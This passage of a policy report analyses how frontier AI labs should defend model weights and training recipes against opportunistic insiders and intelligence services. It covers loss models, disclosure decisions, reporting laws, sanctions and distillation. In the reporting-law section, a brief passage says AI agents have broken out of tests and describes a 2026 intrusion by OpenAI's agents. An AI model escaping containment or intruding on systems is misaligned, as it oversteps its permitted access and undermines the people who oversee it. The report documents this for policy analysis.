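B is better when 0.25*qD*ₛ > 0.10*D*ₒ, or equivalently when *q* > 0.4 × *D*ₒ/*D*ₛ. If the two thefts would do equal damage, the lab should choose B only if it puts the annual chance of an attack by a service above 40 percent. If the service's theft would do ten times the damage, the threshold falls to 4 percent.

A lab can make a rough guess at *q*. If one state aimed one of its 100 or more yearly OC4 operations at one of ten leading labs, chosen at random, *q* would be 0.1 for each lab. If it attacked five of the ten, *q* would be 0.5. Nobody outside the service knows how many operations it would aim at AI labs, so either figure could be badly wrong.

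The lab may still be able to choose by comparing how much each mistake would cost. The next table shows expected yearly losses, assuming a theft by an opportunist costs $100 million.

| *q* | A, if a service's theft costs $100m | B, same | A, if a service's theft costs $1bn | B, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $5.9m | $15.4m | $14m | $19m |
| 0.1 | $9.5m | $17m | $50m | $35m |
| 0.5 | $27.5m | $25m | $230m | $115m |

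Suppose the lab knows only that *q* lies between 0.02 and 0.5. If the damage is equal, wrongly choosing A costs up to $2.5 million a year and wrongly choosing B costs up to $9.5 million, so A is the safer choice. If the service's theft does ten times the damage, wrongly choosing A costs up to $115 million and wrongly choosing B up to $5 million. The lab should then buy B, even without knowing where in the range *q* falls. It would do better to spend its time estimating the damage, which it can study, than arguing about *q*.

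If half a package gave half the benefit, splitting the money could never beat the better of A and B, because the expected loss would always fall between theirs. Huang and Behara (2013), in *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks*, use a more detailed model of targeted and opportunistic attacks and similarly find that a firm with a limited budget does best to put most or all of it into defending against one class. They favour defending against targeted attacks when systems are highly connected and fairly open, and when the possible loss is large compared with the budget, conditions that seem to fit many AI labs. However, security researchers usually use "opportunistic" for attacks on whichever computers happen to be vulnerable, so this model is of limited help with an engineer who steals what he works on.

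A split does make sense when the first few controls in a package provide most of its benefit. A lab that chooses B should therefore probably still block personal cloud accounts.

### Whose losses count

The company and the public may put very different values on the same theft. Suppose, in the row where *q* is 0.1, that theft by an intelligence service would cost the company $100 million but would cost the country as a whole, including the company, $1 billion. The company saves $7.5 million a year by choosing A, but B is better for the country by $15 million. The company has added up its own losses correctly and has no reason to pay for everyone else's.

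A government grant of $8 million a year would make B the better choice for the company, and the rest of the country would still be $14.5 million better off after paying for the grant. The government should tie the grant to the isolated servers, since the company would have bought the upload blocks anyway.

The Gordon-Loeb model, a standard tool in the economics of cybersecurity, gives a similar result for the size of the budget. Under its assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version that also counts costs to people outside the firm. In its example, with no new controls, the company expects to lose $25 million a year and the country as a whole $70 million. Counting the wider loss raises the spending limit from about $9 million to about $26 million. These are rough ceilings because the 37 percent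 limit does not hold for every kind of attack.

The size of the gap between private and public losses is harder to estimate. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent compared with other firms in the same industry. They found no such fall where the attempt failed, which suggests the theft was the cause. A company facing losses like these has a strong motive to protect itself.

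AI labs may suffer less than this. Revenue losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research, perhaps because technology in fast-moving industries soon becomes obsolete anyway. The cases also include only thefts that somebody detected and reported, so the typical theft could be quite different.

The evidence on wider losses is weaker. Kao and Tadepalli found that American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40 percent over ten years, but they warn that this result is less certain than the one for firms. They also found no meaningful effect on the victims' direct competitors. These results are hard to reconcile unless the victims accounted for much of their sectors' exports. This is possible, since more than half of the victims were among the three largest listed firms in their industry.

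Export figures also leave out the harm someone might do with a stolen model, which is what governments worry about most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the legal, reputational and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely. If a thief used the model to attack a hospital, for example, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead as well as harm the developer's business.

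Competition makes the problem worse. According to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, labs may see security as a cost that slows them down, and may invest less if they think their competitors aren't investing. The case against intervention is that leading labs already want to protect their intellectual property and have the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules could also burden small firms most and slow American developers but not foreign ones. These objections are stronger against compulsory standards than against public money, which can pay for extra security without slowing a lab that doesn't want it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities that SL5 needs, so that the government and American companies have the option of using them later.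 This seems a sensible use of public money because several labs could share the results, and no single lab would gain enough to pay for all of it.

### Whether cheap controls make the distinction unnecessary

A security chief might object that the lab should just buy cheap controls, which stop both kinds of thief, and not worry about who is behind an attack.

The objection assumes that the same controls work against both state-directed and opportunistic attackers, which is partly true. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that labs can start on the measures up to ISL3 whatever their threat model. Compartments limit what both a planted agent and a disgruntled engineer can reach. But a control can help much more against one attacker than the other. Package A cuts the opportunist's chance of success by three-quarters and the intelligence service's by only a tenth.

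It also assumes that the lab can afford everything worth having. Nikoofal and Gümüs tested a similar idea in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, using a model of a government defending several targets. A strategic attacker looks at the defences before choosing where to strike, so the government should spread its budget to make the expected damage the same everywhere. A nonstrategic attacker goes for his preferred target regardless, so the government should concentrate on a few of the most valuable targets. Using the wrong plan leads to significant losses, but when the budget is large enough, knowing the attacker's type has no value.

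Their model is about terrorism, but it fits labs reasonably well if each target stands for a route to the same file. An intelligence service can compare routes and use the weakest, while an engineer uses the access his job gives him. A lab can ignore this difference only if it has enough money, specialists and patience from its researchers to defend every route.

Contrary to the last assumption, considerable risk can remain once the cheap controls are in place. Suppose *q* is 0.2. Before buying anything, the lab expects 0.2 successful thefts a year by opportunists and 0.1 by services, so services account for a third. After it buys A, the figures are 0.05 and 0.09, and services account for nearly two-thirds. The better the cheap controls work against engineers, the more the next purchase depends on whether a service is interested. The security chief is therefore right only about the first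 purchases.

### Whether to plan for the strongest attacker

The opposite view is that a lab should always prepare for the most capable intelligence service, because anything less leaves it exposed to the worst outcome. This view depends on three premises.

1. *A defence that stops the strongest attacker stops everyone else.* This is true of a lab that has completed every level up to SL5, because each level includes the ones below it. It is false of a single purchase. Package B is much better than A against a service, yet it leaves an opportunist with a 30 percent chance of success.

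2. *The damage would be so great that the probability hardly matters.* There is a lot to be said for this. With a hundredfold difference in damage, B is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.004. But the defence also has to work. Suppose the attacker is so strong that A leaves its chance of success at 49 percent and B at 48 percent. B is then better only if *q* exceeds 10 × *D*ₒ/*D*ₛ. That is impossible when the service's theft does ten times the damage, and requires a *q* above 0.1 when it does a hundred times. Money spent on an attacker the lab can't stop is money it could have used to stop someone else.

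3. *More possible damage always justifies more spending.* Published models disagree with this. *Game of information security investment* concludes that some risks are not worth fighting and that spending should not rise in proportion to the possible loss. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender who invests first and an attacker who then responds. Depending on the costs, the defender does best by spending nothing extra, by spending enough to deter the attack completely, or by spending something in between and accepting some risk. It also finds that a better response can reduce harm even if break-ins remain just as frequent.

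The case for planning against the strongest attacker is most persuasive for slow projects such as shielded buildings, which a lab can start designing before it decides whether to build them. For other measures, the lab should consider how much each would reduce that attacker's chance of success before considering how frightening the attacker is.

### When a blocked service turns to insiders

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that an intelligence service gives up when its attack fails. Terrorism researchers have long studied attackers who switch targets instead. In the model in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007), strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely. Likewise, if a lab isolates its servers, a service may target the lab's employees instead. Tromblay (2025), writing for ITIF, argues that Beijing coordinates hacking, human sources and companies,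 and that insiders do the most damage. The MSS's Jiangsu branch used both hackers and insiders against aviation companies, though not necessarily because one method had failed.

Suppose a service whose first attempt fails always recruits an insider, who then succeeds as often as an engineer acting alone. With B, the first attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time and the insider succeeds in 30 percent of the remaining cases, for a total of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44 percent. With A, the total is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.10, or 50.5 percent. B's advantage over A shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6.5.

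B is now better only when *q* exceeds about 1.5 × *D*ₒ/*D*ₛ. If the damage is equal, *q* can never be that high, so A is always better. If the service's theft does ten times the damage, *q* has to exceed 0.15 instead of 0.04. A real service would probably coach its recruit, so the insider's chances could be higher than this under either package.

Each package also helps more when the other is in place. If a lab that already has B adds A, and A again cuts the insider's chance to 10 percent, the service's overall chance falls from 44 to 28 percent. A lab worried about intelligence services should therefore not wait for the isolated servers to be finished before adding insider controls. It should also expect the isolation to put more pressure on its staff.

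An intelligence service may also move on to another lab. This protects the first lab, but the public gains little if the second lab's model is just as good. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) finds that a defender does better by allocating resources centrally than by letting each location decide. A government that pays for one lab's isolated servers should therefore check which other labs hold comparable models, and may need to help the least secure of them first.

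## Whom a company tells after a theft

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. Executives told the board and, at a meeting that April, the staff. The public found out from the New York Times in July 2024. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) reports that the executives had not announced the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. According to CryptoSlate, they therefore saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

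The executives based their decision not to tell the public on what the hacker took, which a company can often work out from its records, and their decision not to tell the FBI on who the hacker was, which is much harder to establish. According to Fortune (2024), the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo about his concerns. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* reports that employees worried that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too. That worry was a good reason to improve security even if the executives were right about who the hacker was.

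### Acting on an uncertain judgement

No public evidence contradicts the executives, but a company in their position can rarely be sure. An intruder who appears to use an ordinary home connection may be a government contractor. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners warned that most China-linked hackers now hide behind networks of hijacked home routers and other devices (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Several groups can share one network, so tracing an attack to it does not identify the attacker. A hacker who is acting alone can also sell the files to a government later.

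OpenAI decided that the hacker was a private individual and therefore did not call the FBI, which could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about. That comparison would have been one of the best ways to check whether OpenAI was right.

A company can decide whether to call the FBI without knowing who the intruder is. Suppose a call would cost $500,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, and would save the company $50 million if an intelligence service were responsible. The call is worthwhile if the chance that a service is responsible is above 1 percent, so an executive who is 95 percent sure that the hacker is a private individual should still make it. If the FBI's help would save only $5 million, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and the same executive could reasonably decide not to call. But these figures leave out the benefit to other labs, which the FBI could warn.

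A company may hesitate to tell the FBI because investigators may ask for records it would rather keep private, and news of the breach may leak. The FBI may also want the company to wait before suing or dismissing anyone. These drawbacks are much smaller than those of a public announcement, which could show other attackers where the company is weak before it has fixed the problem. OpenAI could have told the FBI in April 2023 and put off telling the public.

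### What each suspicion calls for

If a company suspects an employee acting alone, it should first preserve the evidence by copying the relevant logs and, where possible, the contents of the work laptop before the employee can delete anything. A few lawyers and investigators can then find out what is missing without alerting the suspect. Google's investigator called Linwei Ding before anyone had found his earlier uploads, so the call warned him while Google still had little evidence to confront him with.

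The company can then sue. A court can order the employee to return the files and stop using them, and can sometimes let the company check whether a new employer has them, as Tesla did with Xpeng. A lawsuit makes the theft public, though a judge can seal the details of the secrets. Suing does little against someone who has already left for a country where the court's orders can't be enforced.

If the company suspects an intelligence service, it should contact the FBI early, and a lawsuit is unlikely to help. It should also warn other labs, because the service may be using the same fake recruiter or software flaw against them. It is sometimes best to let the intruder continue for a while under observation, so that investigators can learn what the service wants and which other accounts it controls. If the company closes the one account it knows about, the service learns that someone has noticed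 and can switch to another. In the GE Aviation case, the FBI similarly kept up Xu Yanjun's contact with an engineer until Belgian police could arrest him.

Watching an intruder is safe only if they can't reach anything valuable. An intruder may need long enough to copy out a weight file that the company can intervene, but would need almost no time to copy a few megabytes of training code.

When the company doesn't know which kind of thief it faces, the two possibilities conflict mainly on when to confront the employee. An early interview may recover a laptop if he is acting alone, but may warn an intelligence service if he is working for one. A reasonable order is to preserve the evidence, cut off his access to the most valuable files under a routine pretext, call the FBI, and then interview him. Calling the FBI makes sense in both cases, since trade-secret theft is a federal crime whoever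 benefits. The company should also discuss the case away from its normal email and chat, which an intruder may be reading.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules could require a company to report a theft. None of them makes the duty depend on who the thief is.

| Rule | Theft that triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | One that is material to investors in a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public | December 2023 |
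| California's SB 53 | Theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State emergency office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it happened; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State financial regulator; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 |
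| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident"; under the code, this can include a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; five days for such a breach under the code | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The securities rule does not apply to a company without listed shares, such as OpenAI in 2023. A listed company has to decide whether a reasonable investor would care about the theft, and the loss of a valuable training recipe could easily meet that test even if no customer data is missing. The thief's identity can affect the timing, because the US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company can't get a delay merely by saying that it suspects a state, but it is more likely to get one while the FBI is watching a foreign intelligence service than while the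 company is preparing to sue a former engineer.

The two state laws' condition about death or injury is a serious gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) use the same wording. If an intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the lab would have no duty to report the theft to either state. The lab might never learn of a later injury, since it can't monitor how someone else runs the stolen model. Neither definition mentions stolen algorithmic insights.

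Earlier bills were broader. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that California's vetoed bill counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar test in the version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025. Under either bill, a lab might have had to report state-directed theft of weights before anyone was hurt.

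Both state laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, as Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A theft of their weights may therefore fall outside the laws, even if someone dies as a result. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

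A company that does have to report can do so in confidence, because both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. It therefore need not worry that a report will immediately alert the thief. Nor does it have to decide who the thief was before reporting, since New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) does not require a report to name the culprit, and the company can amend its report later. The penalties are small compared with the value of a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California up to $1 million per violation, according to Davis Polk (2026).

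European rules come closer to covering a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The EU's Code of Practice for AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP, and mentions the exfiltration of model weights as an example. But the code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, and that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require one.

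If a foreign service stole the weights of an unlisted American lab that had signed the code, the lab might therefore have to tell Brussels within five days but have no duty under these rules to tell anyone in the United States.

The thief's identity matters more in the rules about preparing for a theft. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The EU code requires signatories to specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders, and to run background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, according to ASIS International.

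Legislators are already reconsidering what companies must report, but mainly because AI agents have broken out of tests. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU AI Act did cover it but may not cover future incidents. In November a California state report recommended wider incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the state changes its law, it should remove the injury condition for stolen weights and require a confidential report whoever the suspected thief is. Extending the duty to insights would be harder, because a company can't report every departing engineer who remembers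 something useful. The duty could start with the few recipes that a lab already restricts to named people.

### Warning other labs

A report to a regulator doesn't necessarily warn the next victim. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an issue brief from an industry body for AI developers, argues that incident reporting and information sharing have different purposes, and that rules that confuse them serve neither well. This seems true of theft. A report that reaches California's emergency office after 15 days may help the state judge how large the problem is, but by then an intelligence service could have tried the same method on several other labs.

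Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and members can share technical signs of an attack. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). A warning that stays within the group would not reach xAI or a smaller developer.

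cioNetworks' *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Join Forces to Counter AI Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the three companies have used the Forum to share information about distillation. Distillation is relatively easy to discuss, because the attackers are outsiders and several companies have already complained about it publicly. A lab that warns competitors about a break-in, however, has to admit that its own defences failed.

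Competition law adds to the reluctance. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, says that uncertainty about antitrust law has made AI companies cautious, particularly about sharing large amounts of user data or information that could affect prices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that the Forum's own arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. The risk depends partly on what kind of thief the warning is about. A warning about an intelligence service can consist of malware samples, network addresses and the false name a recruiter used, none of which affects prices or hiring. A warning about a suspected insider names a person the other labs might want to hire. If they all agreed to turn him away, they could face an antitrust case as well as a claim from him. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements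 not to approach each other's staff. A lab that suspects an insider should therefore share the method of theft and leave out the name, unless it is writing to his new employer about specific secrets.

Government channels can avoid some of these problems, because an agency can pass on a warning without revealing which lab was the victim. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and the government, according to FDD. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate. Uren thinks these measures are reasonable but unlikely to stop Chinese distillation. They could be more useful against break-ins, where a lab can block a network address or fix a flaw as soon as it is warned.

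### Reasons to mislabel a theft

A company whose engineer stole its best training recipe has a reason to blame a foreign government. People may forgive it for losing to an intelligence service, but they will ask why it let an employee upload hundreds of files to a personal account. Blaming a state may also bring government help and support the company's case for policies it wants, such as tighter export controls. But if the company comes to believe its own explanation, it may spend money on isolated servers and leave other engineers able to copy files from their desks.

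Playing down a state attack also has advantages. Customers and investors may worry less about a lone hacker, and officials are less likely to ask whether the company can be trusted with dangerous models. A firm that sells to a country may lose business by accusing that country's government. ASML blamed the Chinese government in front of a jury and later played down the government's role, though that doesn't show that either statement was dishonest. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI's executives blamed a private hacker because it was convenient.

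The law discourages only some of this. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who picks the more convenient of two plausible explanations would usually be exempt. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act does not, according to Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

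A board can do more by asking someone who was not responsible for the failed security to present the evidence against the preferred explanation. It should also ask for a probability, because "probably a private hacker" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. A board that hears 60 percent is unlikely to agree that nobody should call the FBI.

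## Government responses: prosecution, sanctions and counter-intelligence

Unlike a company, a government can imprison the thief, freeze a foreign firm's money, put pressure on another government, or share what its spies have found. Each of these deters some thieves but has little effect on others.

### Prosecution

Prosecution mainly deters people who live where American police can arrest them. A convicted engineer in California can lose his freedom, his career and, if he is foreign, his right to stay. But prison sentences can be short. Linwei Ding got a day less than a year, and Xiaolang Zhang got 120 days.

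Longer prison sentences might not help much. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, finds that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Suppose a theft would bring an engineer $2 million, and a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $10 million. On average the theft pays unless his chance of conviction is above 20 percent. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 10 percent, but an engineer who believes that nobody reads the logs will think his chance of conviction is close to zero. A lab that reads its logs may therefore deter him more than a longer sentence would.

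Prosecutors seldom bring intelligence officers based abroad to trial. In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and none of them is known to have stood trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, did stand trial, but only because the FBI persuaded him to travel to Belgium. An indictment can still restrict an officer's travel and show other victims what to look for, but it doesn't stop his service from giving the same task to a colleague.

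### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which gave priority to trade-secret theft and other crimes linked to China, ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so MIT Technology Review built its own database. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

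The conviction figure is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because many of the accused were in China and will probably never face a court. Their choice of cases is harder to justify, because a growing share involved academics who were accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding but not of stealing anything.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. The FBI had investigated him as a possible spy, but prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements. They said he had hidden a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which is barred from funding joint work with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count. The judge found no evidence that Hu had meant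 to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

Xie, Lin and colleagues studied the initiative's wider effect in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country and 45 percent intended to avoid applying for federal grants. Affiliations on published papers also showed a steady rise in moves from the United States to China. The survey is good evidence of fear, though frightened people may have been more likely to answer it. It is harder to say how many departures the initiative caused, because the pandemic and generous Chinese research funding came in the same years.

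The initiative's defenders point out that some of its cases, such as those against Xu and Xiaorong You, involved real theft. In early 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative, said his review had found no sign of racial bias in the charging decisions, though he accepted that the programme had created a damaging impression of bias. Defenders can also argue that undisclosed jobs matter, because a talent contract may oblige a researcher to hand over work that American taxpayers funded.

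These are good reasons to prosecute theft and to look into some hidden contracts, but they don't show that prosecutors needed a programme named after a country. The department charged Ding under the same laws two years after the initiative ended. The fear the initiative created also harms security. The FBI caught Xu because David Zheng agreed to cooperate, and a researcher who expects agents to treat her as a suspect may not tell anyone when a stranger offers her money for a talk.

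### The sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

Sanctions can hurt firms that prosecutors can't bring to court. On 19 October 2026, 60 days after a judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage, the State Department sanctioned his company Zhisuan and four entities connected to its investor.

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report at least once a year on foreign people and firms involved in significant theft of American trade secrets, and to sanction them unless he waives the sanctions. The theft must be likely to cause, or have contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The Act applies whether or not a foreign government is involved. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen secrets and two of his companies, according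 to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the department's reason for each of the October sanctions:

| Target | What it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's start-up | Knowingly took part in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management, known as MiraclePlus | The venture capital firm behind the incubator Ding joined | Supported the theft by giving Zhisuan seed money for a stake |
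| Phase I and Phase II | Two funds that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Zhiyuan Enterprise | A partnership that Phase I owns | The same |

The Act lists twelve penalties and requires at least five for each firm. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs sanctions, lists five for the MiraclePlus funds. One freezes their American property and prohibits all transactions with them, except imports of goods. The other four ban large loans from American banks, foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers and significant American investment. The freeze already covers most of what these four forbid, so they may have been included mainly to reach the required five. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that Americans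 have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its funds. Zhisuan got no grace period.

The sanctions needed much less proof than the espionage charges. Prosecutors had to prove Ding's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Act, officials decide for themselves, and "knowingly" includes cases where a firm should have known. The clause on supporting a theft omits "knowingly", so the department did not have to find that MiraclePlus suspected anything. MiraclePlus invested after the uploads for which the jury convicted Ding, so its money can't have contributed to the theft, though it may have helped him use what he had taken.

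In January an FBI official said that Ding stole on behalf of China's government. In October, IANS reports, the State Department said only that he had stolen to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies, and it cited only the theft convictions. The government thus punished an opportunistic theft as a threat to the country without having to say a state was behind it. The Act is therefore useful when nobody knows who ordered a theft, but it also gives an innocent investor little protection.

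The Act covers only thefts since 5 January 2023, which excludes the nearly 600 files that Ding had uploaded by July 2022. It treats anyone in the United States as a US person, so it can't be used against Ding while he is there. It expires in January 2030.

China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, but the sanctions don't depend on the result.

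Zhisuan probably has little left to lose. MiraclePlus has more, because some of the start-ups it backs may want American investors or customers. But the two listed funds hold Chinese currency, so they depend less on American banks than a dollar fund would. The largest effect may be on other investors, since a Chinese venture firm that hopes to raise money in America now has a reason to ask how a founder who has just left Google can promise to copy its systems. An intelligence service doesn't raise money from American investors, so the same threat has little effect on it. Export restrictions also rely on the target's dependence on America, and could hurt Fujian Jinhua because it needed American equipment to make its chips.

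### Measures against distillation

Distillation is harder to punish under existing law. 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), a Chinese article on the American debate, explains that prosecutors can't easily pursue people abroad for computer fraud, and that a trade-secret claim needs proof that particular answers gave a competitor its capability. The Act used against Zhisuan has a similar problem, because a developer would struggle to claim an answer as a trade secret after selling it to a customer. It might have a better case for reasoning it keeps hidden.

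The administration has mostly relied on warnings so far. In its April memo, NSTM-4, the White House called foreign distillation a national security threat and judged existing laws inadequate, according to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The arguments became more urgent in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. The administration threatened Treasury sanctions, and Chinese state media responded with pieces such as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, three agencies named six companies.

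According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had neither issued a comprehensive policy on distillation nor used it as grounds for adding a company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms. Zhou describes a response that relies on bans on government purchases of Chinese models, support for American competitors and technical defences. Some of those defences come from developers. Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which had helped people copying the model to extract its reasoning.

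Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would use export controls and sanctions against foreign firms that distil American models, and would create a public list of offenders. Accounts of its progress conflict. 虎嗅网 reported on 10 July that the House had passed it, while 何, writing on 29 July, mentioned only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. It was apparently not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen argues that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

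Critics cited by 何 think the bill defines distillation too broadly because it relies on breaches of a developer's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the definition to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic copying. That seems right, because researchers who openly publish a small distillation project, as the Shanghai team did, are a poor target for federal sanctions. The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each listed company, and the muddled dates in the September advisory show why this is needed.

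Sanctions would deter some of the six companies more than others. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad and has shares listed in New York, so it has a lot to lose. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for other reasons, yet the agencies still accused it of distillation in September 2026. Some of the alleged copying may predate the listing, but the case gives little reason to expect that another export restriction would stop a company already under one. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic nonetheless wants tighter export controls. Its better argument for them is that a company with fewer chips can do less with whatever it copies.

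A second bill would avoid most of these difficulties. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), members of both parties want the standards agency NIST to write guidance on stopping distillation and to bring companies together on cyber defence. Guidance won't deter anyone, but a developer can use it without knowing who is behind an account.

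### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Diplomatic pressure can work only if the government under pressure controls the thieves. The clearest test is the promise Presidents Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015 against hacking for commercial gain. The promise still allowed spying for national security.

Obama had some leverage because he had signed an order in April 2015 permitting sanctions on people and companies that profit from hacking. A few weeks before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. The threat was therefore directed at companies that sold abroad, although it was meant to change what the state did.

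Intrusions did fall, but the promise may not have been the main cause. The security firm FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after the indictment of the five army officers. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of hacking groups and American pressure had all contributed. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks after the promise. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two hackers who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and American officials accused China of breaking its word.

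Plausibly, the army did less commercial hacking while the MSS took over the work and hid it better. If so, the pressure and the reorganisation together gave American companies a year or two of relief. That is worthwhile, and more than convicting one agent is likely to achieve, but a lab could not have relied on it to protect a model for long.

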